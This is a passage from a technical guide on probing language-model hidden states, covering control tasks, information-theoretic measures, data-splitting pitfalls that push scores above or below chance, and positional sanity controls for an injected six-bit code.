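The four columns are linearly independent, so any truth table can be written as a weighted sum of them. For example, adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by 4 gives AND. Adding the middle two, subtracting twice the last and multiplying the result by 20/3 gives XOR. A layer trained to compute ANDs therefore also makes XORs readable.

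This is the most concrete of the explanations, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the results in LLaMA. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the theorem about ANDs proves only that suitable weights exist, for designed encodings and a fixed number of active features. Newgas trained the layer directly on the ANDs.

A commenter on the post proved that making every XOR of n features linearly readable, including XORs of three or more, takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. This is therefore possible for at most about 24 features in a state with 4,096 (2¹²) numbers.

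The finding affects how an experimenter should draw the signal. If the second bit were 0 in every training passage, the first bit would equal the XOR of the two, and a probe for the first bit could give weight to both directions. In passages where the second bit is 1, XOR is the opposite of the first bit, so if the two directions were equally strong, they would cancel and the probe's accuracy there would fall to 50%. Drawing all six bits at random, as in the running example, prevents this. A penalty on large weights probably helps too. In the table above, reading out XOR takes weights of 6.7 and 13.3, while AND or a single bit needs none larger than 4, so a penalised probe would tend to rely on the single bit.

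### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure what a probe does fit, rather than what it could fit, which the calculations so far concern. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. They measured selectivity, the gap between the real and control accuracies, on held-out sentences.

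| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 intermediate values | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 intermediate values | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so nearly all its extra capacity went into memorising. Cutting it from 1,000 intermediate values to 10 lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and almost quadrupled its selectivity. Penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences also helped at some settings. Dropout, at the time the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help consistently. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of an MLP with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

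Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that linear probes are always better. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and the MLPs scored 92.3% and 93.9%. After tuning for selectivity, the MLPs still scored higher than the simplest probe or close to it, which suggests that the simplest probe couldn't use some of the grammatical information in the hidden states.

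The running example needs a different control task, because its real labels are already random. For the one-bit probes, the experimenter can assign a 1 to 32 of the 64 codes at random and a 0 to the rest, then train the probe to predict this new bit. A probe that reads a bit from that bit's own direction will do well on the real bit but poorly on the new one, while a probe that first identifies the code and then looks up its label will do well on both.

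Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. If the control task's randomness ensured that the representation contributed nothing, a probe should score the same on any representation. They compared GPT-2 with a copy with randomly reset weights. An MLP probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6% on the trained model to 45.7% on the random one, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

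The problem reversed one method's ranking. Li and colleagues had also developed a method without a separate probe, in which they trained a short prefix that made GPT-2 itself output the part of speech. By selectivity, this looked like the worst of the three methods, with a score of 19.8 against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But by the random-model test, it learned the least on its own. It reached only 13.1% on the real task, hardly better than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.9%.

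The objection is sound, because a probe must identify a word before it can memorise the word's tag, and some states make this easier than others. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, for example, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. They suggested that word identity was harder to read from the second layer. Since selectivity depends on both the probe and the states, it is a fair way to compare two probes at position 60 in the same layer but a poor way to compare layers or models.

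### The case for the strongest probe

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be weak. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) cites earlier studies on both sides and uses an MLP with 50 intermediate values as a compromise. According to Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can, because a weak one may miss information that is there.

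The argument is easiest to see in terms of mutual information, which measures how much the hidden state h reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the code before reading h, which is log₂ 64 = 6 bits for 64 equally likely codes. H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of h. No actual probe can do better, so a probe's average loss on new passages, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right code, is at least H(Y | h). Subtracting that loss from 6 bits gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason to restrict the probe.

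For an injected signal, however, the experimenter already knows the mutual information. It is 6 bits at position 60, because an ideal reader could in principle reconstruct the whole text so far, including the code, as the first section explained. At position 30 it is 0 bits. Neither figure depends on how well the model carries the code forward. The strongest conceivable probe would only confirm these figures, but an experiment is still needed to measure how easily a probe of limited power can recover the code.

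### Charging for effort

Xu and colleagues (2020) made that limit part of the definition. Their usable information, or V-information, replaces the ideal reader with the best member of a chosen family V of probes, such as all linear ones:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family V can achieve when it sees h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without h. Unlike mutual information, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h) can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can put information into a form that probes in V can use more easily. This is consistent with Alain and Bengio's observation that linear classifiers did better on deeper layers.

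Take the linear probe from the first section that names the right code 20% of the time. Suppose that it always gives its top choice a probability of 20% and divides the rest equally among the other 63 codes. Its average loss is

0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(63/0.8) ≈ 5.50 bits,

so it has extracted about 0.5 of the 6 bits. If the same probe gave its top choice 90% instead, its accuracy would be unchanged but its loss would rise to 7.47 bits, and the estimate would be below zero. Probes that fit their training data perfectly tend to be overconfident in this way, so a negative figure may say more about the training than about the states.

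Usable information takes for granted that someone can find the best probe in the family. It doesn't charge for the number of examples this takes. Voita and Titov (2020) did, in *Information-theoretic probing with minimum description length*. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, and that the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version known as online coding, the sender transmits a first block of N₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

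L = N₁ × log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p(y | h) over all later labels,

where p always comes from a probe that has trained only on earlier blocks.

Sending the labels for all 1,440 training codes without a probe takes 1,440 × 6 = 8,640 bits. Suppose the sender splits them into blocks of 90, 90, 180, 360 and 720, which take an average of 6.0, 6.0, 5.8, 5.5 and 5.0 bits per label. The total is 7,704 bits, a saving of 11%. A probe that reached the same 5.0 bits in the last block but was already at 5.2 in the second would have a lower total, because it needed fewer examples. Memorising labels doesn't reduce the total, since the sender encodes each label before the probe trains on it. If the labels were unrelated to the states, the saving would be zero on average, or negative if the probe was overconfident.

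### A capacity curve

Training a series of ever larger probes on the same states shows the effect of capacity more directly. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B and synthetic logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed several candidate answers in random order and in identical roles, so that surface features did not reveal the right one. The model solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it could write out its reasoning. The researchers tried to recover the final answer from the last layer's hidden states, taken before the model had written any reasoning.

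Han and colleagues trained four probes, ranging from a diagonal scorer with one weight per coordinate to an MLP with 6.3 million parameters. Each trained for 120 epochs without a weight penalty or early stopping. Training accuracy rose with probe size, from .300 to .959. Held-out accuracy stayed between .157 and .193 across all 24 combinations of probe and checkpoint, where guessing would give .176. None reached .226, the threshold they had set in advance as a sign of a hidden signal, even though they did not correct for making 24 comparisons.

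The largest probe memorised nearly all its training puzzles but scored no better than chance on new ones. Extra capacity can raise a probe's held-out score above chance when training and test data share words or labels, which Hewitt and Liang's control task exploits, but it did not do so here. Nor did the probe learn to solve the puzzles itself from the hidden states, which was possible in principle because each puzzle determines its answer. However, Han and colleagues compared probe sizes only on states from before the reasoning. The result doesn't show that a larger probe would fail at later positions, where they used a planted signal to confirm that their usual, much smaller probe could detect an answer.

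### Choosing and reporting two probes

The experimenter should train both a ridge-penalized linear probe and a small MLP on the same states. The linear result is easier to interpret, and the MLP shows whether the linear probe has missed something. Both need regularization, which should be chosen using part of the 1,440 training passages (240 of them, say) and never the 480 test passages.

One difficulty is that an MLP may score lower than a linear probe merely because it trained badly. Spiridonov and colleagues avoided this when they measured how much of its input a layer of an image-recognition network preserves. Their larger probes computed

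Wh + b + W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. They set W and b to the best linear solution and W₂ and b₂ to zero, so that each probe started out identical to the linear one and any later improvement on new data came from the additional training. Larger probes often recovered more, but the sign of the difference between trained and random networks was the same for the linear and the largest probe in 18 of 20 cases. The same construction works for codes if a softmax follows.

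The injected bits can also test the MLP probe. If two linear probes can each recover one bit almost perfectly, both bits are in the state, and the MLP should learn their parity. If it can't, it has too little data or the wrong training settings, and its failure on a harder label is only weak evidence that the state lacks that label.

For each probe, the report should give the accuracy on training and held-out passages, the held-out loss in bits, the accuracy on the control task, the number of weights, and the penalty with the range of values tried. Training accuracy helps show how much the probe has memorised. A linear probe with 100% accuracy on training passages and 20% on new ones has memorised most of its codes but, if the split is clean, has also found a real trace. Both probes should be tried with a similar number of settings, because the best of 50 MLPs can look better than a linear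 probe that was tried only once.

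## Splitting the data so that the probe cannot memorise labels

A probe can memorise random labels that are tied to words, as Hewitt and Liang's control task showed. If the same words occur in the training and test data, this memorisation can produce false positives. *The Lazy Encoder* (Bisazza and Tump, 2018) demonstrated this with networks that translated French into Italian, German or English. Bisazza and Tump assigned a meaningless binary feature to a random half of the French vocabulary and trained probes to predict it from the networks' word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any context is added. On test sentences, a linear probe was right 86% of the time and a non-linear one 98%.

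The networks had never encountered this feature, but the probes could still predict it by memorising each word's value during training, because a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs.

Bisazza and Tump tested whether word embeddings encode grammatical number, gender and tense. A probe could have appeared to find these features by memorising each word's label, so they split the 30,000-word vocabulary randomly in half, trained the probes on words from one half, tested them on words from the other, and averaged the results over five such splits. Probes on the embeddings then did about as well as always guessing the most common class. Probes on the networks' recurrent states, which take the rest of the sentence into account, still did clearly better.

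The 98% result is sound evidence that the embeddings preserve each word's identity, but it is a false positive if taken as evidence about the feature. Similarly, in the running example, a probe that stores a label for each code is adequate if the experimenter only wants to know whether the code's identity has reached position 60. The same probe can mislead if the question is whether the hidden state records the six separate bits.

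### Seen and unseen words

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposed a way to measure this kind of memorisation. One could simply compare a probe's accuracy on test words that did and didn't occur in training, but words missing from the training data tend to be rare, and rare words may be harder for other reasons. The paper makes the two groups comparable in three steps:

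1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves and train the probe on only one of them.
2. Count a word as seen if it occurs in that half but not in the other, and as unseen if it occurs only in the other half.
3. Compare the probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words in a separate test set.

The paper applies this to a Czech-to-English translation model, with part of speech as the label. The table gives the gap between seen and unseen words, in percentage points, for the model's static word embeddings and its contextual output states.

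| Training sentences | Embeddings, linear | Embeddings, MLP | Output states, linear | Output states, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 14.2 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

A word's contextual state varies from one occurrence to the next, so it is harder for a probe to identify the word and look up its label, and the gap never exceeds 4.4 points. The paper concludes that stronger probes memorise more, but its figures support this only for the output states. On the embeddings, the linear probe has the larger gap at every training set size. After training on 30,000 sentences, the MLP is right on 94.2% of unseen words and the linear probe on 88.0%, so the MLP has less to gain from memorising. A small gap can therefore mean that a probe generalises well, even if it could also memorise a lot.

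The method mostly measures rare words, because a word that occurs in k training sentences has about a (1/2)^k chance of falling entirely into the unseen half, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten sentences. Bisazza and Tump's division of the vocabulary avoids this, but according to the 2020 paper it has a possible flaw when applied to contextual states, since "unseen" words still stand next to the training words and may influence the training words' hidden states. Neither problem arises with an injected code, because every code is equally common and each passage contains only one.

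### Copies, groups and neighbours

Training and test data can share more than words. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) looked for exact copies in two widely used archives of time series. In one data set, 79 of the 173 test series also occurred in the training set. A standard classifier got all 79 right but only 68.1% of the others, so its overall score of about 83% overstated how well it handled new series. In another data set, the classifier got 98.6% of the new series right but none of the repeated ones, because the copies had conflicting labels.

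Leaks can also occur without exact copies. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, used a set of questions about scientists, with several per person. With a random split, an MLP probe reached an AUC of 0.904 on a Llama model and 0.867 on a Mistral model. When all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split, its AUC fell to 0.765 and 0.681. The paper notes that the evaluation also changed from a single held-out set to cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, so the split may not explain the whole drop. The AUC of a different detection method fell by only about 0.01 and 0.02 on the same two models.

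Neighbouring token positions pose a similar risk. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), models read long sequences from processes with a slowly changing hidden state, and linear probes predicted what an ideal observer would believe about that state at each position. A random split places test positions between nearby training positions with almost the same answer. Across 240 combinations of model and process, this made little difference to the median R² (the share of variance that a probe explains), which was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on held-out sequences. But for one of the slowest processes, R² was 0.88 with a random split, 0.74 on held-out sequences, and 0.64 when the probe trained on the start of a stretch of text and was tested on the rest. The random split also hid a steady decline in R² as the processes became slower.

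In each of these cases, related examples have related labels. Assigning codes at random removes this link between passages. If two passages from the same news article receive independent codes, recognising the article doesn't help a probe predict either code. But several hidden states taken from one passage are still linked, because they share its code.

Suppose that the experimenter reads positions 56 to 60 of all 1,920 passages and assigns each of the 9,600 states to training with a probability of 75%. A test state then has at least one companion from its own passage in training with a probability of

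1 − (1/4)⁴ ≈ 99.6%.

If the five states from a passage are similar enough, the probe can predict nearly every code without finding any trace of it. It could do just as well at positions 26 to 30, before the code has appeared. Because each passage was assigned one label, the experimenter should keep all states from a passage on the same side of the split.

Reusing a passage with different codes causes the opposite error. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts knowledge stored in the model. Each example came in two versions, one with a contradiction and one without. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the closest training example to a test state was a near-copy with the opposite label. At layer 8, accuracy was 24.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When Yen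 kept both versions on the same side of the split, it rose to 56%. Reversing the faulty probe's predictions would have given 75.6%, which is no more meaningful than 24.4%.

The same thing can happen with injected codes. If the experimenter uses only 480 passages, runs each with four different codes and splits the runs at random, a probe that identifies a test passage and predicts a code paired with that passage in training will always be wrong.

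### Three splits

The running example allows three kinds of split, which differ in what the training and test data may share.

| Split | Same carrier on both sides? | Same code on both sides? | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | possibly | yes | The probe can label more examples from the same collection |
| Carrier-disjoint | no | yes | The probe can recognise a familiar code in a new passage |
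| Label-unique | no | no | The probe can work out a code it has never seen |

A random split is carrier-disjoint if every passage occurs only once and supplies only one hidden state, as in the running example. Searching for duplicates is still worthwhile, because large text collections often contain the same passage more than once.

A carrier-disjoint split is enough to show that the code's identity is present at position 60. The probe may have memorised what each of the 64 codes looks like there, but this helps on carriers not seen in training only if the code has left a recognisable trace.

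A label-unique split, here meaning one in which no signal value occurs in both training and test data, tests the stronger claim that the hidden state encodes the code's value in a format that extends to new values. The term "label-unique" has no settled meaning, and could also describe a data set in which every example has its own label. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used such a data set in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They tried to read the value of each integer from 0 to 999 off its embedding. Each integer has only one embedding, so any split keeps the labels apart. In the running example each code has 30 passages, so the experimenter has to separate the codes deliberately.

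### Naming a code the probe has never seen

Suppose 48 of the 64 codes go into training and 16 into the test set. With 30 passages per code, this again gives 1,440 training and 480 test passages.

A classifier with 64 labels can't correctly predict any of the 16 new codes, just as it can't identify a random vector that first appears in the test set. If the classifier is a least-squares probe with a constant term, its predicted scores for each passage add up to 1, because the target scores in every training passage do. Each new code gets a score of 0, so at least one code from the training set must score above 0, and the highest score always goes to a training code. The probe is therefore wrong on all 480 test passages, even if the hidden state records all six bits perfectly.

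The probe needs an output that can describe codes that were not in its training data. The three main options are six separate bits, a number from 0 to 63, and a vector to compare with a list of candidates. The table shows the nominal chance for each option, which is how often a blind guess would succeed.

| Output | What counts as correct | Nominal chance |
|---|---|---|
| Six bits | a given bit | 50% |
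| Six bits | all six bits | 1/64 ≈ 1.6% |
| Number | the right number after rounding | 1/64 ≈ 1.6% |
| Vector | the right code among all 64 | 1/64 ≈ 1.6% |
| Vector | the right code among the 16 new ones | 1/16 ≈ 6.3% |
| Vector | the right code rather than one alternative | 50% |

The bits are the natural choice in the running example, and accuracy per bit is more sensitive than accuracy on the whole code. If the probes get each bit right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they get all six right only 26% of the time.

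A number gives the bits unequal weight. The first bit changes the number by 32 and the last by 1, so the first bit accounts for 75% of the variance. A regression could reach an R² of 0.75 without any information about the other five bits, but it would seldom predict the right code.

To match vectors, a probe can give each candidate k the score

s_k = (Uh) · (Va_k),

where a_k is a list of numbers that describes the candidate, and the matrices U and V bring the hidden state and the description into a common space. Because U and V are the same for all candidates, the probe can score a new one as soon as it has a description. Han and colleagues used this form for their logic puzzles, with the model's own hidden states for the candidate answers as descriptions and a common space of only four dimensions. As *Automating SBOM Generation with Zero-Shot Semantic Similarity* (2024) recounts, the general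 approach goes back to Palatucci and colleagues, who predicted semantic properties from brain scans and used them to identify words that did not occur in the training data.

The list of candidates affects the chance level. When Han and colleagues predicted which wrong answer the model would mention next, they compared accuracy with 1/(K − 1) instead of 1/K for K candidates, because a probe could reach 1/(K − 1) just by learning to rule out the right answer. Similarly, a probe that could only tell new codes from familiar ones would be right 1 time in 16, even with all 64 codes on the list.

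The opposite bias arises if the 16 new codes are on the list during training, because the probe learns that they are never correct. Kadlčík and colleagues avoided this by training their classifiers to choose only among the training integers and then testing them on the full list of 1,000.

### Bit strings and nonsense words

Whether a probe can extend to new codes depends on how the model represents them. Suppose that the hidden state at position 60 is

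h = c + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₆d₆,

where c comes from the carrier, b₁ to b₆ are the bits, and each bit has its own direction d. Training on 48 codes shows the probe every direction many times, with the other bits in many combinations. A new code only combines the same six directions differently, so the probe can read it.

Now replace the codes with 64 nonsense words such as "blick" and "dax", each a single token, and number them at random from 000000 to 111111. The model never sees the numbering. The state might then be

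h = c + e_w,

with a separate direction e for each word w. A 64-way probe with a carrier-disjoint split could identify every word perfectly. Six bit probes could do just as well, since a linear probe can attach any bits to 64 independent directions. But the 16 new words have directions that the probes have never encountered, and the bits assigned to them are arbitrary. On those words, each bit probe would be right 50% of the time on average, although the identity of every word is fully present.

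One of Kadlčík and colleagues' controls is an example of this. They shuffled the embeddings among the integers, so that the vector for 42 might belong to 917. Each integer still had its own distinct vector, but their probes identified none of the held-out integers. With unshuffled embeddings, the best probe was nearly perfect on most of the models tested, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

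This success depended on the probe's output format. Kadlčík and colleagues compared four outputs: a linear regression on the number, a regression on its logarithm, a match with its binary digits, and a match with a set of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. The waves consistently did best. A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), reports that wave-based probes were also the most accurate in the internal layers of six models. An earlier paper, *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), had also tested number probes on new values, training on 80% of the numbers in a range and testing on the rest.

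The exception was OLMo 2 32B, on which the wave-based probe did poorly. Yet this model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it evidently has access to the numbers' values in some form. A probe may therefore fail with a label-unique split because the state lacks the value or because the probe is designed for the wrong format.

If 48 directions from a codebook of 64 random directions are used for training, they span only 48 of the state's 4,096 dimensions. A new random direction has about 48/4,096 = 1.2% of its squared length in that span, so a linear map fitted to the 48 captures almost nothing about how the model transforms the new one. Drawing a fresh direction for each of 1,440 training trials raises the share to 35%. A fixed codebook is therefore suited to testing whether the probe can identify known directions in carriers that were not used in training, while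 fresh directions are suited to testing whether it can reconstruct vectors it has never seen.

### Measuring reliance on familiar codes

The experimenter can adapt the seen/unseen-word method to measure how much a bit probe relies on recognising whole codes. Of the 30 passages for each of the 48 training codes, 20 are used for training and 10 for a test set of familiar codes. This gives 960 training passages, 480 test passages with familiar codes and 480 with new ones. A probe that gets 95% of bits right on familiar codes and 93% on new ones is mostly reading the bits, while one that gets 95% and 52% is mostly recognising codes. The two test sets are comparable without further selection because the carriers are new in both and the codes were sorted at random.

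A new code is still made of familiar parts, so the experimenter has to decide which parts may appear in both the training and test sets. In *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) probed whether sentences used phrases like "hit the road" idiomatically or literally. They trained on 21 phrases and tested on 7 others. When they chose the 7 at random, some shared a verb with a training phrase, as "hit the wall" would. When they instead chose 7 phrases whose verbs occurred in no other phrase, the probe lost the small benefit of familiar verbs, and the average AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.841 for BERT, an early transformer, and from 0.772 to 0.749 for static embeddings.

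In arithmetic, familiar parts of an input can help a probe much more. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small model to add pairs of numbers between 1000 and 4999, with some wrong answers in the training data. They then looked for the first digit of the correct sum in the model's hidden states. This digit is the sum of the two leading digits, or one more if there is a carry. A probe could memorise the 16 possible pairs of leading digits and be right about half the time, even on additions it had never seen. Du and colleagues therefore applied the model's own output step to the hidden states instead of training a probe that could memorise these pairs.

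Single bits of an injected code can appear in both the training and test sets, because the aim is to test whether the probe can read them in new combinations. However, holding out full codes does not stop an MLP probe from memorising the parity of two bits, because the four combinations of those bits still occur in the training codes and the MLP can learn the answer for each.

### How a split pushes scores below chance

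Each bit is 1 in exactly 32 of the 64 codes. If 26 of the 48 training codes have a 1 in some position, only 6 of the 16 test codes do. A probe that finds no signal tends to predict the value that was more common in training. If it always predicts 1, it is correct on 6/16 = 37.5% of test passages. If it also fits accidental features of the carriers, it won't always predict 1, and its expected accuracy lies between 37.5% and 50%.

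An imbalance of this size is common. With a random choice of 48 codes, a given bit is at least two codes away from an even split 39% of the time and exactly balanced 23% of the time. A probe that always gave the more common training value would average 41.5% accuracy on the test codes over all possible splits. Repeating the experiment with many random splits does not correct this, because the value that is more common in the training codes is always less common in the test codes.

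The hidden state fully identifies each nonsense word, but a bit probe's prediction for a new word depends only on the probe's constant term. The probe could score 40% on new words, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model encodes the bits in reverse.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) studied the most extreme case, in which each example in turn is the whole test set. Suppose there are 50 ones and 50 zeros. Ones make up 49/99 of the training labels when the held-out example is a 1, and 50/99 when it is a 0. A probe that outputs only the training average therefore scores every 0 slightly higher than every 1, so its AUC over all 100 predictions is 0. In simulations with random features and labels, penalised logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23. Two other kinds of classifier, which depend less on the training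 average, both scored 0.48.

The bias can also distort the choice of penalty. A strong penalty pulls predictions towards the training average, so the bias affects it more, which makes weak penalties look better than they are. For a probe with 4,096 inputs, this favours the settings that allow the most memorisation.

Equal numbers of each label do not always prevent the problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes a brain-imaging experiment with four runs, each measuring conditions A and B once. The condition has no effect on the measurement, which is 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second. To cancel out the effect of order, A comes first in two runs and second in the other two.

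Suppose A came first in the test run. In the other three runs, A's measurements are 10, 20 and 20, and B's are 20, 10 and 10. The classifier learns that higher values mean A. In the test run A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so accuracy is 0% even though A and B are equally frequent in every training and test set. Comparing the averages of the two conditions doesn't reveal the problem, because they are the same.

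In the running example, the genre of the passage could cause the same problem as trial order. If each bit value occurs equally often with news and with fiction overall, then a surplus of news among the training passages whose bit is 1 means a deficit of news among those in the test set. The effect is small with hundreds of passages per genre but could be large with a few dozen. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on such a variable alone. Here, that means giving the probe the genre instead of the hidden state and checking whether its accuracy differs from 50%.

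### Balancing the codes, and what it costs

A simple way to balance all six bits at once is to keep each code on the same side of the split as its complement, the code with every bit reversed. For example, 011010 is paired with 100101. Each pair then contributes one 0 and one 1 to every position. The 64 codes form 32 pairs, and assigning 24 pairs to training and 8 to the test set makes every bit 1 in 24 of the 48 training codes and 8 of the 16 test codes. A probe that always gives the same answer then scores exactly 50%.

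Pairing each string with its complement does not balance combinations of bits. The first two bits differ in both 011010 and its complement, 100101, so one side of the split could still contain too many pairs whose first two bits differ. An experimenter who also wants to probe the parity of the first two bits should choose the pairs so that these bits are equal in half the pairs on each side.

Holding out all 16 codes that begin with 11 would test the probe on a combination of bits absent from training, but it would also unbalance the labels. The first bit would be 1 in only 16 of the 48 training codes and in all 16 test codes. A probe that detected no signal would therefore tend to predict 0 and could score 0% on that bit.

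The carrier-disjoint split also needs to be balanced across codes. If the experimenter chooses 1,440 training passages at random, one code may have 28 of its 30 passages in training and only 2 in the test set. A probe that always predicted this code would be right in 2 of 480 cases, or 0.4%, when the nominal chance is 1.6%. Splitting each code's passages 22 to 8 gives 1,408 training and 512 test passages, and always predicting any one code is then right 1.6% of the time.

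Balanced splits are worth repeating because some codes may be easier to read than others, so any one set of 16 could be unusually easy or hard. Dividing the 32 pairs into four groups of 8 and testing on each group in turn covers every code once. The experimenter can then repeat this with new groups. Only the probe needs retraining, because the hidden states stay the same.

The penalty also has to be chosen with codes the probe has not trained on, because otherwise the choice favours settings that help the probe recognise familiar codes. Setting aside four of the 24 training pairs provides 8 codes and 240 passages for choosing it, but leaves only 40 codes for training.

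The larger drawback is the small number of distinct codes. The 480 test passages contain only 16 codes, so they provide far fewer than 480 independent tests of whether the probe extends to new codes. Running more passages with the same 64 codes would not help much. With 11 bits, there would be 2,048 codes, enough to give each of the 1,920 passages its own, and a test set of 480 passages would contain 480 new codes. But then no code would occur twice, and a classifier could not learn to recognise any of them. If the model stored the codes arbitrarily, with no pattern shared between them, the experimenter would find nothing, even though every code could be identified from the hidden state. Using 64 codes 30 times each is a compromise that lets the experimenter test both extension to new codes and recognition of repeated ones on the same hidden states.

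## Controls where the signal cannot be present

A balanced split does not protect against every mistake. For example, the experimenter may have saved the wrong token's hidden state, or a software bug may have let the code influence earlier positions. Running the whole procedure on hidden states that cannot contain the code is a good way to catch such errors, because the probe should then do no better than guessing.

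### Why position 30 must be at chance

In a causal model, the hidden state at position 30 depends only on the first 30 tokens:

h₃₀ = f(x₁, …, x₃₀).

In the running example, all of these tokens belong to the carrier, and the experimenter assigned the code without regard to the carrier. The code Y is therefore independent of h₃₀. Let g be any probe trained on other passages. On a new passage, it is right with probability

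P(g(h₃₀) = Y) = Σ P(g(h₃₀) = y) × P(Y = y) = 1/64 × Σ P(g(h₃₀) = y) = 1/64,

where the sums run over the 64 codes. The first step uses independence, the second uses the fact that all codes are equally likely, and the third holds because the probe always names exactly one code. The size and type of the probe don't matter. Even an MLP that has memorised every training passage averages 1.6% on new ones, and a one-bit probe averages 50%.

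The probe also depends on the training codes, so Y must be independent of those too. This requires a split balanced across codes, such as the earlier one with 22 training and 8 test passages per code. Each test passage is then equally likely to have any code, whatever the training codes were.

The control is worth running even though its result is known in advance, because it uses the same passages, labels, split and type of probe as the main readout. For example, if states from one passage end up on both sides of the split, the probe will beat chance at position 30 too. The control cannot detect errors that affect only later positions.

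### Staggered bits

Each of the six bits has its own token, so each becomes available at a different position. Position 43 comes after bits 1 to 3 and before bits 4 to 6. One-bit probes trained there may succeed on the first three bits but must average 50% on the last three. A 64-way probe can at best identify three bits and guess the others, so its expected accuracy is at most 1/8.

| Position | Bits that can be present | Best possible average accuracy on the code |
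|---|---|---|
| 40 or earlier | none | 1.6% |
| 41 | 1 | 3.1% |
| 42 | 1–2 | 6.3% |
| 43 | 1–3 | 12.5% |
| 44 | 1–4 | 25% |
| 45 | 1–5 | 50% |
| 46 or later | 1–6 | 100% |

These readouts can reveal an off-by-one error in position, which the readout at position 30 would miss because it is 11 places before the code. This error is easy to make because Python counts from 0. Item 43 in a list of hidden states belongs to the 44th token, unless the tokenizer adds a start-of-text token. An experimenter who overlooks this would be able to read bit 4 at what they think is position 43.

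Position 43 also provides a positive control. It is bit 3's own token, so bit 3 should be almost perfectly readable there in early layers. If all six probes are at chance, the data or the probes' training is faulty.

### Earlier uses of the control

*Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) used positions before the target word as a sanity check. It trained probes on the hidden state of each word in five-word sentences, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", to predict properties such as whether the subject was singular or plural. With GPT, an early causal model, the probes were at chance on every word before the subject and nearly perfect on the words after it. With BERT and ELMo, which use context from both directions, the probes could predict the subject's number even from the "the" before it.

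Klafka and Ettinger also probed GloVe vectors, which represent each word without its context. These probes were at chance on every word except the target, so no other word revealed the answer by itself. To ensure this when probing for the subject's number, for example, they used only past-tense verbs, because the present-tense forms "question" and "questions" would have revealed it.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, probed LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on questions asking for the sum of two numbers, a and b. They trained linear probes at every token position to predict the logarithm of each number, and could recover a number's value at any position after it. At positions before b, the probes for b did about as well as probes for a third number, c, which they drew at random and never showed to the model.

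For each question, a, b and c all had the same number of digits, between 2 and 10, so a model that has read a could already represent the length of b. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, length alone explains about 99% of the variance in log₂ b. A probe placed between a and b could therefore reach an R² of 0.99 without any information about b's actual digits. Comparing with c corrects for this because length predicts c equally well.

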